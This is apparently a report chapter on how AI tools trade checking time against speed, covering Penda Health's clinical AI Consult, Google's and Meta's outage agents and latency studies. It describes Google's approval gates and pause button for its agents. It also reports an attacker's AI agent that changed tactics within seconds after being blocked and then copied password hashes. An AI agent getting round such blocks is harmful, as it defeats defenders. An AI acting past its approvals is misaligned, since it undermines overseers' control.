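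The guideline's three-hour limit for possible sepsis without shock leaves time to check uncertain cases. Prescott and colleagues call sepsis *probable* if it is the most likely diagnosis and *possible* if another diagnosis is also likely. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* found that patients with possible sepsis and a low risk of shock died at similar rates whether they received antibiotics early or late. At the hospital where the researchers developed their model, patients with probable sepsis did better with antibiotics in the first hour, whatever their risk of shock.

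COMPOSER-LLM's thresholds only partly match this advice, because the risk score measures how likely sepsis is, while the harm from waiting also depends on how ill the patient is. A patient in shock with a score of 0.6 would go through the check, although the guideline recommends immediate treatment. Staff would usually notice shock without an alert, but the hospital could still add a rule to skip the check for patients in shock or with a high NEWS2 score.

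### How AI Consult checks a clinician's work

With AI Consult, the clinician makes the decision and a language model checks it in the background. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool for its clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised year and then see patients on their own. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one of them, Vyonne Njeri, described a four-month-old boy with a fever who she thought had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. The boy was still in the room, so she could act on the advice. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

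The first version, in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the second version automatically sends the record to the model whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves on. These fields cover the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. The clinician can keep working while the model processes the record.

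The reply is green, yellow or red. A green check mark means the model found no concerns. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. A red pop-up signals a serious safety concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

An early version of Penda's tool showed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green mark to show that the check had finished and they could move on.

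Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it responds quickly. Reasoning models had advantages on difficult medical questions, but Penda judged that quick feedback mattered more, because clinicians would not use advice that came too late to act on. Korom and colleagues don't report testing that judgment. The tool can run on any model, so Penda could switch if a more accurate one became fast enough.

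Speed also depended on the software around the model. During the first month, researchers observed clinicians and found that replies arrived late. Response times had risen sharply as more clinicians sent requests at once, much as they did on the busy server that Barazandeh and colleagues tested. Penda rewrote its code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

### When the decision window closes in a consultation

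In an early design, AI Consult ran only when a patient moved to another room, such as the laboratory or the pharmacy. The patient had not yet had the test or taken the drug, but the clinician had often already explained the plan. To follow the AI's advice, she would have had to call the patient back and contradict herself, which clinicians found uncomfortable. In practice, the advice had to reach her before she told the patient what would happen next.

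Moving the AI's check to the moment a clinician leaves a field in the electronic record made the advice timely only for those who typed during the visit. Some wrote their notes afterward, so a patient could be collecting a medicine before the AI had any record of the prescription, and a faster model would not have prevented this. Penda coached these clinicians to type as they worked and to wait for the feedback before taking the next step.

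The check can also come too early. In testing, closing a red warning about one field made the system review the next field, even if the clinician was still typing in it. The model then found gaps in the unfinished text and raised another red warning. Penda changed the trigger so that closing a warning no longer started a new check.

### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The comparison covers 39,849 visits. For clinicians without access, the tool ran invisibly, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

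| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, first month | Reduction with AI Consult, later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

In the later weeks, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they had not improved. This difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

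The study can't separate the effect of faster replies from that of coaching in the improvement after the first month. Penda fixed the slow software during that month, but it also adjusted the warnings, and from March it added coaching and gave clinicians figures on how often they left red warnings unresolved. In the AI group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%.

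One death during the first month shows why correct advice isn't enough. A baby came in with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult issued several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw the warnings, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably. They judged that following the advice might have prevented the death.

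The checks also took clinicians' time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The difference was largest in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests clinicians spent the time responding to its advice. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so three extra minutes per visit could make a queue noticeably longer. The study measured errors for the patients clinicians saw, but not the harm to those who had to wait.

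### The 2026 randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a randomized trial focused on patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. *Treatment failure* meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

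Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The AI group had slightly more treatment failures but lower adjusted odds of failure, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. If treatment fails more often at clinics with many patients in the AI group, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Michigan Public reported refers to the adjusted odds, since the raw number did not fall.

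The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The tool did improve the records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Better records may reflect better care, but a clinician could also satisfy the tool by writing more without treating the patient differently.

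The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4%. Some clinicians may have disagreed with the advice, and others may have seen it too late to change the plan. The trial's results don't distinguish between these reasons.

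Clinicians sometimes had good reason to reject the advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a study of the same tool, found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Of these 115 recommendations, 67 ended up in the final notes. But in 118 visits, clinicians completely removed a risk that had been in their original notes. A reply within three seconds leaves the model little time to check its own advice, so the clinician has to check it. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that they were seldom wrong.

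Visits in the trial lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so AI Consult did not add the three minutes found in the earlier study. Clinicians may have become quicker at using it, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

### What the Kenyan studies leave open about speed

Both studies compared care with and without AI Consult. Neither compared a fast model with a slower, more accurate one, or varied how long clinicians waited for a reply. Penda's choice of GPT-4o was a reasonable judgment based on watching clinicians, but the studies don't show that it was the best one. A reply that takes ten seconds might work just as well if the clinician is still examining the patient, but it might be useless if she is about to hand over a prescription.

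The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral. Its results apply mainly to consultations in which a delay of seconds matters because the conversation moves on, and they provide little evidence about patients whose condition is worsening by the minute.

Penda could test speed directly by randomly assigning some clinicians to the current model and others to a slower, more accurate one, then recording when each reply arrived and whether the patient had already heard the plan. If the slower model's advice were better but clinicians followed it less often, the results would show how long a wait the extra accuracy justified. A third group could receive the current model's replies after an artificial delay, which would separate the effect of waiting from the effect of better advice. Ethics reviewers might reasonably object to delaying red warnings, so the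 delay could apply only to yellow ones.

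## In an outage or cyberattack, should an agent wait for the cause?

An agent usually shouldn't wait to find the cause of an outage if a safe, reversible action could stop the harm sooner. Google's engineers restore service first and find the cause afterward, and the company now uses AI agents to help with both. An agent still has to learn enough to choose the right action, because a restart won't correct a bad setting. A cyberattack can leave even less time, since an intruder may spread to other machines within minutes. But acting too fast also causes failures. In November 2026, the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to security patching.

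### Why engineers act before they know the cause

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes four phases of an outage. SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep Google's services running. First, an alert pages the on-call engineer. The engineer then tries to stop the harm, often without knowing what broke. Once users can work normally again, engineers look for the root cause and fix it permanently. Finally, they write a review of what went wrong and how to prevent a repeat.

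This order works because a few actions fix many faults. Google keeps a list of standard mitigations, such as moving traffic away from a failing location, undoing a release, restarting a program or adding capacity. If one data center returns errors and the others don't, moving its users elsewhere helps whether the fault is a broken cable or a bug in software that runs only there.

In the hypothetical payment outage, suppose the engineer had started switching customers to the backup payment provider at 2:06 and the switch had taken two minutes. Customers could have resumed paying at 2:08 instead of 2:20. Someone would still have had to correct the traffic setting, but the shop would not have lost sales during that work.

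Some outages require a diagnosis first. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an agent that investigates outages at Meta, reports that mitigation times there varied more than tenfold. Engineers ended some incidents by reverting a change or moving traffic, but in others they had to repair data or retrain a model. Moving users to another data center doesn't help if the corrupted data is there too.

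*AI in SRE*, a longer paper from Google by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, argues that undoing a release is also getting riskier. As AI speeds up programming, dozens of other changes may follow a faulty one before anyone notices the fault. Returning to the last good version would remove all of them, including security patches. The paper recommends building in switches that turn off one piece of code and leave the rest running. But an engineer has to know which piece is at fault first, so using these switches makes at least a partial diagnosis more important.

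### From alert to action at Google

Google's agents start gathering evidence before an engineer sees the alert. A system called AI Alert has about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, with links to the source data. It runs many queries at once to search widely in that time. If the engineer's alert has to wait for the search to finish, a two-minute delay uses about 15% of the 13-minute quarterly allowance described earlier.

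Another agent, AI Operator, then investigates several hypotheses in parallel and chooses a mitigation. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, the agent looks for the cause before it chooses, so it doesn't strictly follow the engineers' order. That does little harm if it finds the cause in a minute or two. If it takes longer, a standard mitigation that fits the symptoms may be the better first step.

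AI Operator can't carry out the action itself. It sends a request to a separate control system, which performs a dry run, predicting what the action would change without changing anything. The control system also confirms that the action concerns an open incident and checks for other actions already under way. An action's risk depends on its timing. Moving traffic out of one location may be safe at night but dangerous at a regional peak, when the other locations have little spare capacity. Malesevic and Heiser add, in a shorter overview also titled *AI in SRE*, that agents can consult the risks Google has recorded for past incidents.

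AI Operator can act on minor incidents without approval. It needs an engineer's consent for critical operations and whenever the control system detects unusual risk. Waiting for that engineer could easily take longer than all the automatic checks together. Paging the engineer while the agent is still investigating can shorten the wait.

After the action, the control system checks whether the action took effect, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, the agent investigates again and looks for another mitigation. Google's instructions for a mitigation can include how to confirm that it worked and how to reverse it. If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with everything it has found. Engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

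Carlesso and Medrano Llamas illustrate a similar process with a simulated outage. Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant for engineers, recommends a restart based on the symptoms. The engineer approves, but the restart fails. The assistant then notices that no other program on the same group of machines is failing, so the fault is probably in this program or its settings. The engineer points it to the source code, and in under two minutes it finds an error in a recent configuration change and drafts a correction for him to review.

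The restart was a reasonable guess, but it was wrong. The assistant might have skipped it by checking recent changes first, but doing that every time would delay recovery from outages that a restart could fix. Because this outage was simulated, the two-minute diagnosis isn't evidence of how fast the assistant works in real ones.

### What Google has measured

Google's clearest result comes from an A/B test comparing incidents handled with and without a tool. The tool suggested one likely cause and ways to verify it, and engineers did the rest. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the tool cut the average time to mitigation by 10%, which would save three minutes on an incident that takes half an hour to mitigate.

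The paper reports a larger reduction of roughly 44% from Investigation Dashboards, which collect the evidence for an incident on one screen and run automatic checks that product teams wrote. That figure covers only the incidents the dashboards support, and the paper doesn't describe how Google made the comparison, so the figure doesn't show that the dashboards are four times as useful.

Both tools help engineers find the cause, and both shortened the time to mitigation. Diagnosis and mitigation evidently overlap, since a good guess about the cause helps an engineer choose the right action. Neither figure measures what happens when an agent acts alone. AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, and its paper includes one in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to stop the problem.

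### Diviner and the value of a partial diagnosis

Meta's Diviner investigates causes and leaves mitigation to people. It has assisted in several thousand incidents, mainly in the systems that rank and recommend content.

Much of the design of Meta's system guards against answers that are plausible but wrong. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a confident wrong answer can send engineers in the wrong direction, while an unresolved investigation leaves them where they were. Meta therefore turns past incidents into short records of the symptoms, the cause and the evidence that distinguished it from other causes. The engineers responsible for each service also write down the checks they would run. When an incident starts, a lead agent chooses a plan and gives separate questions to worker agents, which run independent checks at the same time. The agents can use past incidents to suggest a cause, but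 they need evidence from the current incident to support it.

Diviner also records why a check returned nothing. A search of the right logs that finds no errors can count against a hypothesis, but a search that times out isn't evidence either way. An agent that confused the two could rule out the true cause because a database was slow.

Before Diviner gives a conclusion, another agent compares it with the evidence and sends unsupported claims back for another check. These rounds are limited, and the whole investigation has a deadline. If the cause is still unresolved, Diviner returns what it has, which may be a useful direction, a possible cause it has ruled out, or the next test to run.

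In the payment outage, such an agent could have reported at 2:08 that no requests were reaching the payment servers, and suggested checking how traffic was being distributed. The cause would still have been unknown, but the engineer would have had a good reason not to start undoing the payment release at 2:10.

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gave at least a useful direction in 60%. It did best on hardware, network and other infrastructure faults, finding the exact cause in 55% of cases. It did worst on cases involving experiments, in which Meta tests a change on some users, finding the exact cause in 25%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to missing data, such as records of which users received which version and when.

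The median investigation took about 15 minutes. In a more recent set of about 100 incidents, the first useful hypothesis came after a median of seven minutes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced engineer may diagnose a familiar failure faster than that.

Meta addressed this by letting Diviner start earlier, in response to weak warning signs, before a problem is serious enough to alert an engineer. In matched incidents, this made its results available a median of about half an hour sooner. In 40% of them, the results were ready before an investigation triggered by the incident itself had begun. The checks take as long as before, but much less of that time falls within the decision window. Weak signs are often false alarms, so Meta has to limit how much work each one can trigger.

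### Did Diviner shorten outages?

Teams whose experts had written checks for their own services took about 52% less time to mitigate an incident after detecting it when they used Diviner (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Teams without such checks took only 0–10% less time. Meta didn't assign incidents to Diviner at random, so easier incidents, better monitoring or more staff could explain part of the difference.

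In a separate test, Ghosh and colleagues gave past incidents to a Claude model with and without Diviner's plans, tools and records. With these, the model scored 11 percentage points higher on finding the exact cause and took 52% less time on average. They made no clear difference to how often it gave a useful direction or how well evidence supported its claims.

In this test, the more careful system was also the faster one. A generic agent has to work out which checks to run during the outage, whereas engineers had decided much of this for Diviner beforehand. The test doesn't show which part of the design made the difference, and it didn't measure whether faster diagnoses led to faster mitigation.

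### How often diagnoses are wrong

Models do worse with only a written description of an outage. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built *CloudIR-Bench* from 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, GitHub, Atlassian and two Google services. They removed sentences that gave away the answer, then asked models for the cause and the mitigation. They checked 375 answers of each kind by hand, from three models. The models got 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations right, but most of the right answers lacked detail. Only seven of the 375 causes matched the engineers' account precisely.

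In one incident, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests. A model's diagnosis was a problem with the "backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. The real cause was a change to the system that distributes traffic. The model's answer mostly restated the symptom, and an engineer who followed it would have started looking in the wrong place.

The models abstained from naming a cause in just 16 of the 375 cases, and from suggesting a mitigation in six. Yet they had only short summaries to work from, so in many cases the best answer would have been "there is not enough evidence."

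The results are only weak evidence that choosing a mitigation is easier than naming the cause, as it should be if one action can fix many faults. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, got 39% of mitigations right and 27% of causes, but the other two models did worse on mitigations. Many of the wrong mitigations contained factual errors, which are dangerous in instructions someone may follow in a hurry. Google's fixed list of actions prevents an agent from inventing a command, though the agent can still choose the wrong action.

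These models were fairly old and had no access to logs or tools. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave models more information: alerts from the failing system and a map of how its parts depend on each other. They ran 48,000 simulated investigations with six open models. The best accuracy for a model's first hypothesis was 31% on a small system and 3.5% on a larger one. A hypothesis counted as correct only if it named both the faulty part and the type of fault.

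The researchers also studied how the investigations went wrong. They defined 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in about 3,000 transcripts. Four were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis:

- settling on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence contradicted it

When one of these appeared, the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points lower. An operator could use software to detect some of them. For example, if an agent has run the same query three times, the software could stop it and pass its findings to the engineer so she doesn't have to keep waiting.

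Investigating step by step often produced no more correct diagnoses than answering in one pass. Removing the records of calls between services usually improved the diagnoses, because models that had those records concentrated on them and overlooked other connections. Current models would probably do better than the ones tested, some of which were very small. An operator should still test whether extra steps improve an agent's diagnoses before making engineers wait for them.

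### How fast intruders spread

In a cyberattack, waiting can give an intruder time to reach more machines. Security companies track how quickly this happens with *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest was 27 seconds.

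A 15-minute investigation would take about half of the average breakout time. An engineer who has 30 minutes to respond to a page, as Google allows for less urgent services, might respond after the intruder has spread to other systems. In the fastest case, no person could approve an action quickly enough, so an organization that wants to stop such an attack has to authorize some actions in advance.

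AI is making some attackers faster. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization that CrowdStrike traced. After the organization's defenses blocked the attacker's AI agent, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts. A defender who blocked the first attempt and then studied it for 20 minutes would have been too late to protect those passwords.

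Other attacks leave more time. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports on an intrusion in which AI agents did weeks of work in less than a day. Another security company, Sophos, concludes in *Nowhere, man* (2026) that AI hasn't yet brought a "sea change for practical defense". The reported speeds may also not be typical, because they come from companies that sell protection and describe the attacks they happened to observe.

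### When to disconnect a machine before confirming an attack

There seems to be no comparable average cost for a mistaken shutdown, and one would mean little because the harm depends on what the agent turns off. Disconnecting one employee's laptop for ten minutes is a nuisance, but disconnecting the server that controls everyone's accounts could stop the whole company from working or, in a hospital, delay treatment.

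Suppose an agent sees signs that an intruder controls a shop's payment server, and it needs ten minutes to check. Disconnecting the server would stop sales and cost $2,000 a minute. If the attack is real, there is a 20% chance that the intruder will spread during those ten minutes and do $1 million of damage.

If the attack is 30% likely to be real, waiting has an expected cost of $60,000. Disconnecting the server at once has an expected cost of $14,000 in sales lost to a false alarm, so the agent should disconnect it and investigate afterward. If the attack is only 5% likely to be real, the expected cost is $10,000 for waiting and $19,000 for disconnecting, so the agent should check first. If the machine is a laptop that costs almost nothing to disconnect, the agent should disconnect it before investigating in both cases.

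To make this choice, the agent needs a rough probability that the attack is real and an estimate of what the shutdown would interrupt. It doesn't need to know who the intruder is or how they got in. It can look for a smaller action, such as blocking one account. Disconnecting a machine from the network but leaving it on also preserves evidence in its memory, which a restart would erase.

### The outages of November 2026

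Security patches involve a similar choice. Installing one immediately closes a hole that attackers could use, but testing it first can reveal that it breaks something. The choice now comes up more often because AI finds flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

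That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the NSA within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

The link to security patching is clearest at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching that followed an alert about PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The agency said only that its network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. The company didn't explain what the fix was for, so its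 outage can't count as an example of a rushed security patch.

It is therefore too early to blame the whole series on haste. The experts and officials quoted in The Straits Times consider hurried patching a likely major factor, but the newspaper also reports that the causes remain unclear. One of the experts, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, says haste could lead to outages because emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

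Organizations can reserve their fastest patching for the most dangerous flaws. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. The others may still be dangerous to leave unpatched, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that criminals now use language models to do this. Once a patch is public, each day an organization spends testing it gives attackers another day to exploit the flaw.

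Installing a patch in stages reduces the risks of both haste and delay. An agent could patch a few machines, confirm that they restart and work normally, and then patch the rest. If the patch prevented the first few from restarting, most of the organization's machines would still be running. Google planned to roll out configuration changes in stages after one disrupted Gmail worldwide for 65 minutes in April 2022, according to an incident report that Tran and colleagues reproduce.

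## How do impatient users and operators change how much an AI checks?

Users rarely change how long an AI checks, but operators do, often because users dislike waiting. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans to slower reasoning models. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its programming tool, Claude Code, and restored it five weeks later after complaints. Experiments suggest that people tolerate a 20-second wait when nothing is urgent, but they may not in an emergency.

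### An experiment with 2, 9 and 20 seconds

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States do written tasks with a chatbot. About half did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The chatbot used the same model throughout, but its software held back the first word of each answer for 2, 9 or 20 seconds. After that, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

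The researchers found no effect of the delay on people's behavior. Those who waited 20 seconds sent about as many requests as those who waited two. The kind of task made more difference. People sent an average of 6.2 requests in creation tasks and 5.1 in advice tasks.

The delay did affect how people rated the answers, but only slightly. On a seven-point scale, answers averaged 5.8 for thoughtfulness after 2-second waits and 6.1 after waits of 9 or 20 seconds. Usefulness averaged 6.2 after 2 seconds and 6.4 after 9, while ratings after 20 seconds didn't differ clearly from either.

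Many people didn't notice the delay. Of the 140 who did, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% described frustration, anxiety or disruption. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, but NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, a summary from the researchers' university, reasonably warns that people may trust slow systems too much.

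### Why people may be less patient in an emergency

The participants lost nothing by waiting. On average, they rated how rushed the tasks felt at about 26 to 35 out of 100. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less tolerant in professional or time-critical work. In an outage that costs $2,000 a minute, a 20-second wait costs about $670.

The participants also had little else to do while they waited, whereas an on-call engineer can give up on the agent and start undoing a change. The analysis covers only people who finished the survey, so it can't show whether the longer waits made anyone quit.

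*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025) cites a study of typed chats between people. Participants under time pressure rated their chat partners as less involved and were frustrated even when an indicator showed that the other person was typing. An engineer might react the same way to an agent whose window shows only that it is working.

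People also seem to be less patient when they are speaking. Maslych and colleagues had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Of the participants, 57% preferred a character with the shortest delay, compared with the third or so expected if speed made no difference, and 61% liked one with the longest delay least.

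Some characters filled the pause with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the 4- and 6.5-second replies seem faster, but it didn't significantly improve ratings of the character's competence or people's willingness to talk to it again. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating.

These conversations weren't urgent either, and the characters had bodies and faces, so the results may not apply directly to a voice assistant on a phone. Still, Maslych and colleagues cite research suggesting that a silence of more than four seconds can feel like a breakdown in conversation. A voice assistant that searched the web for 80 seconds without speaking would be silent for 20 times that long.

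### Rating a slow answer highly and being willing to wait

Someone can like a slow answer and still be reluctant to wait for another. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured both reactions in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and can vote for the better answer. The typical answer took 20 seconds.

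They measured whether each answer took longer than usual for its length and model, because hard questions tend to get longer answers, which would skew a direct comparison of slow and fast answers. They also looked at how slow the same model was for other visitors that day, since a busy server delays answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

Visitors were not detectably more likely to vote for slower answers. The results rule out an increase of more than about 1.4 percentage points for an answer that took twice as long. But when the wait doubled, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 points, from an average of 23%. The test based on busy servers gave a similar but less precise estimate.

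Most of this loss came from very long waits. In the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the share of visitors who continued hardly varied. That share was 3.6 percentage points lower in the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, than in the fastest tenth. An agent on this site could therefore have spent 40 seconds on a check without losing many users.

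Chen and colleagues also studied 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations. The typical reply took six seconds. Users were 2.2 percentage points less likely to send another message after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth, and most of that drop appeared as soon as replies were slower than the fastest tenth. The effect was clearest for the GPT-3.5 models and small or uncertain for the GPT-4 generation.

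Neither dataset shows how many people left while waiting for an answer. The compar:IA data include only completed answers, so they would omit the engineer in the payment outage, who gave up after four minutes. A person who doesn't ask a second question may also have got what they needed from the first answer. Maslych and colleagues cite research in which website users often gave up when a response took more than 12 seconds, but people may expect an AI agent to take longer than a web page.

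Votes are also a poor guide to how much work went into an answer. To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer almost instantly instead of having the model write a new one. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes both when they unfolded on the screen and when they appeared at once. The same text won 57% of its votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Checking answers in advance and storing them would save an operator time in an emergency, but users might trust those answers less than ones written on the spot.

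### How many people choose slower answers

Few people choose a reasoning model when they have to select it themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new model, GPT-5, that could switch to reasoning automatically. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

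Much of this increase probably came from the automatic switching, since people are unlikely to have become so much more patient within days. The earlier figures also don't prove that people had rejected slower answers, because some may not have known that the option existed or when it would help.

Users can also cut reasoning short after it has started. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes an "Answer now" button in ChatGPT that does this. The button suits an emergency better than a menu setting, because the user can decide once she knows how long she can wait. But she doesn't know what the model would have found if it had continued.

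### OpenAI's faster default

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching ChatGPT users to reasoning on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still choose reasoning from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". But if free users returned to their earlier habits, fewer than 1% would use reasoning on a given day.

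The Decoder points out that Instant was also the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost-cutting, but OpenAI's notes don't mention cost. They also don't report how the change affected accuracy.

A month later, on January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced reasoning for people who had chosen it. It lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking's Standard and Light settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard on February 3.

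The January change also lowered the Extended setting by mistake. People who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days, until OpenAI restored the setting on February 4.

### Claude Code's five weeks at medium effort

Anthropic acted on complaints about waiting and then on complaints about quality. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Code used high reasoning effort by default when the model Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Users reported that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Long reasoning also consumed more of their usage allowance.

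In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. The company made medium the default in Claude Code on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the tool. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium.

Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

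On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort as the default and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they preferred to start with the more intelligent setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks. By the time the company published its account later that month, the newer Opus 4.7 had an even higher default.

The number of mistakes the lower setting caused is unknown, because Anthropic gives no figure and another change also affected the model from March 26. That change was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, so that old sessions would resume faster. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic also reports a 3% drop on one test, but that came from a later instruction to write shorter answers.

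An agent that stops reasoning sooner may also run fewer tests, and users can't easily tell when this happens.

### How targets can shorten checks

OpenAI's mistake with the Extended setting and Anthropic's bug both reduced reasoning by accident. An operator can also reduce checking unintentionally while pursuing another goal, such as a latency target.

Suppose an agent gets 1,000 questions a day. It can check 900 of them in ten seconds each, but the other 100 need an 80-second web search. Its manager asks for 95% of answers within 30 seconds, and an engineer meets the target by stopping every check at 30 seconds. Without the full search, the agent gets 40 of the 100 hard questions wrong instead of 10. If it gets 20 of the easy ones wrong either way, its overall accuracy falls from 97% to 94%.

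The manager sees that every answer now arrives in time. The target required only 50 of the slow answers to be faster, but the engineer's rule cuts the search short on all 100. To notice the problem, the operator would have to record which answers went out with an unfinished check and measure their accuracy separately.

Measuring usage can also lead operators to reduce checking. An operator might test two versions of a chatbot, one that takes about 111 seconds to answer and another that checks less and takes about 55. If its users behave like those on compar:IA, about 2.7 percentage points more of them will ask a second question with the faster version. The operator may conclude that people prefer that version, even if it makes more mistakes. Some of the extra questions may come from people trying to correct a wrong answer.

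During an outage, usage is an especially poor measure of success, because the best result is for the engineer to ask one question, fix the fault and close the window. An operator should instead measure how soon the service recovers and how often the engineer has to undo a wrong fix.

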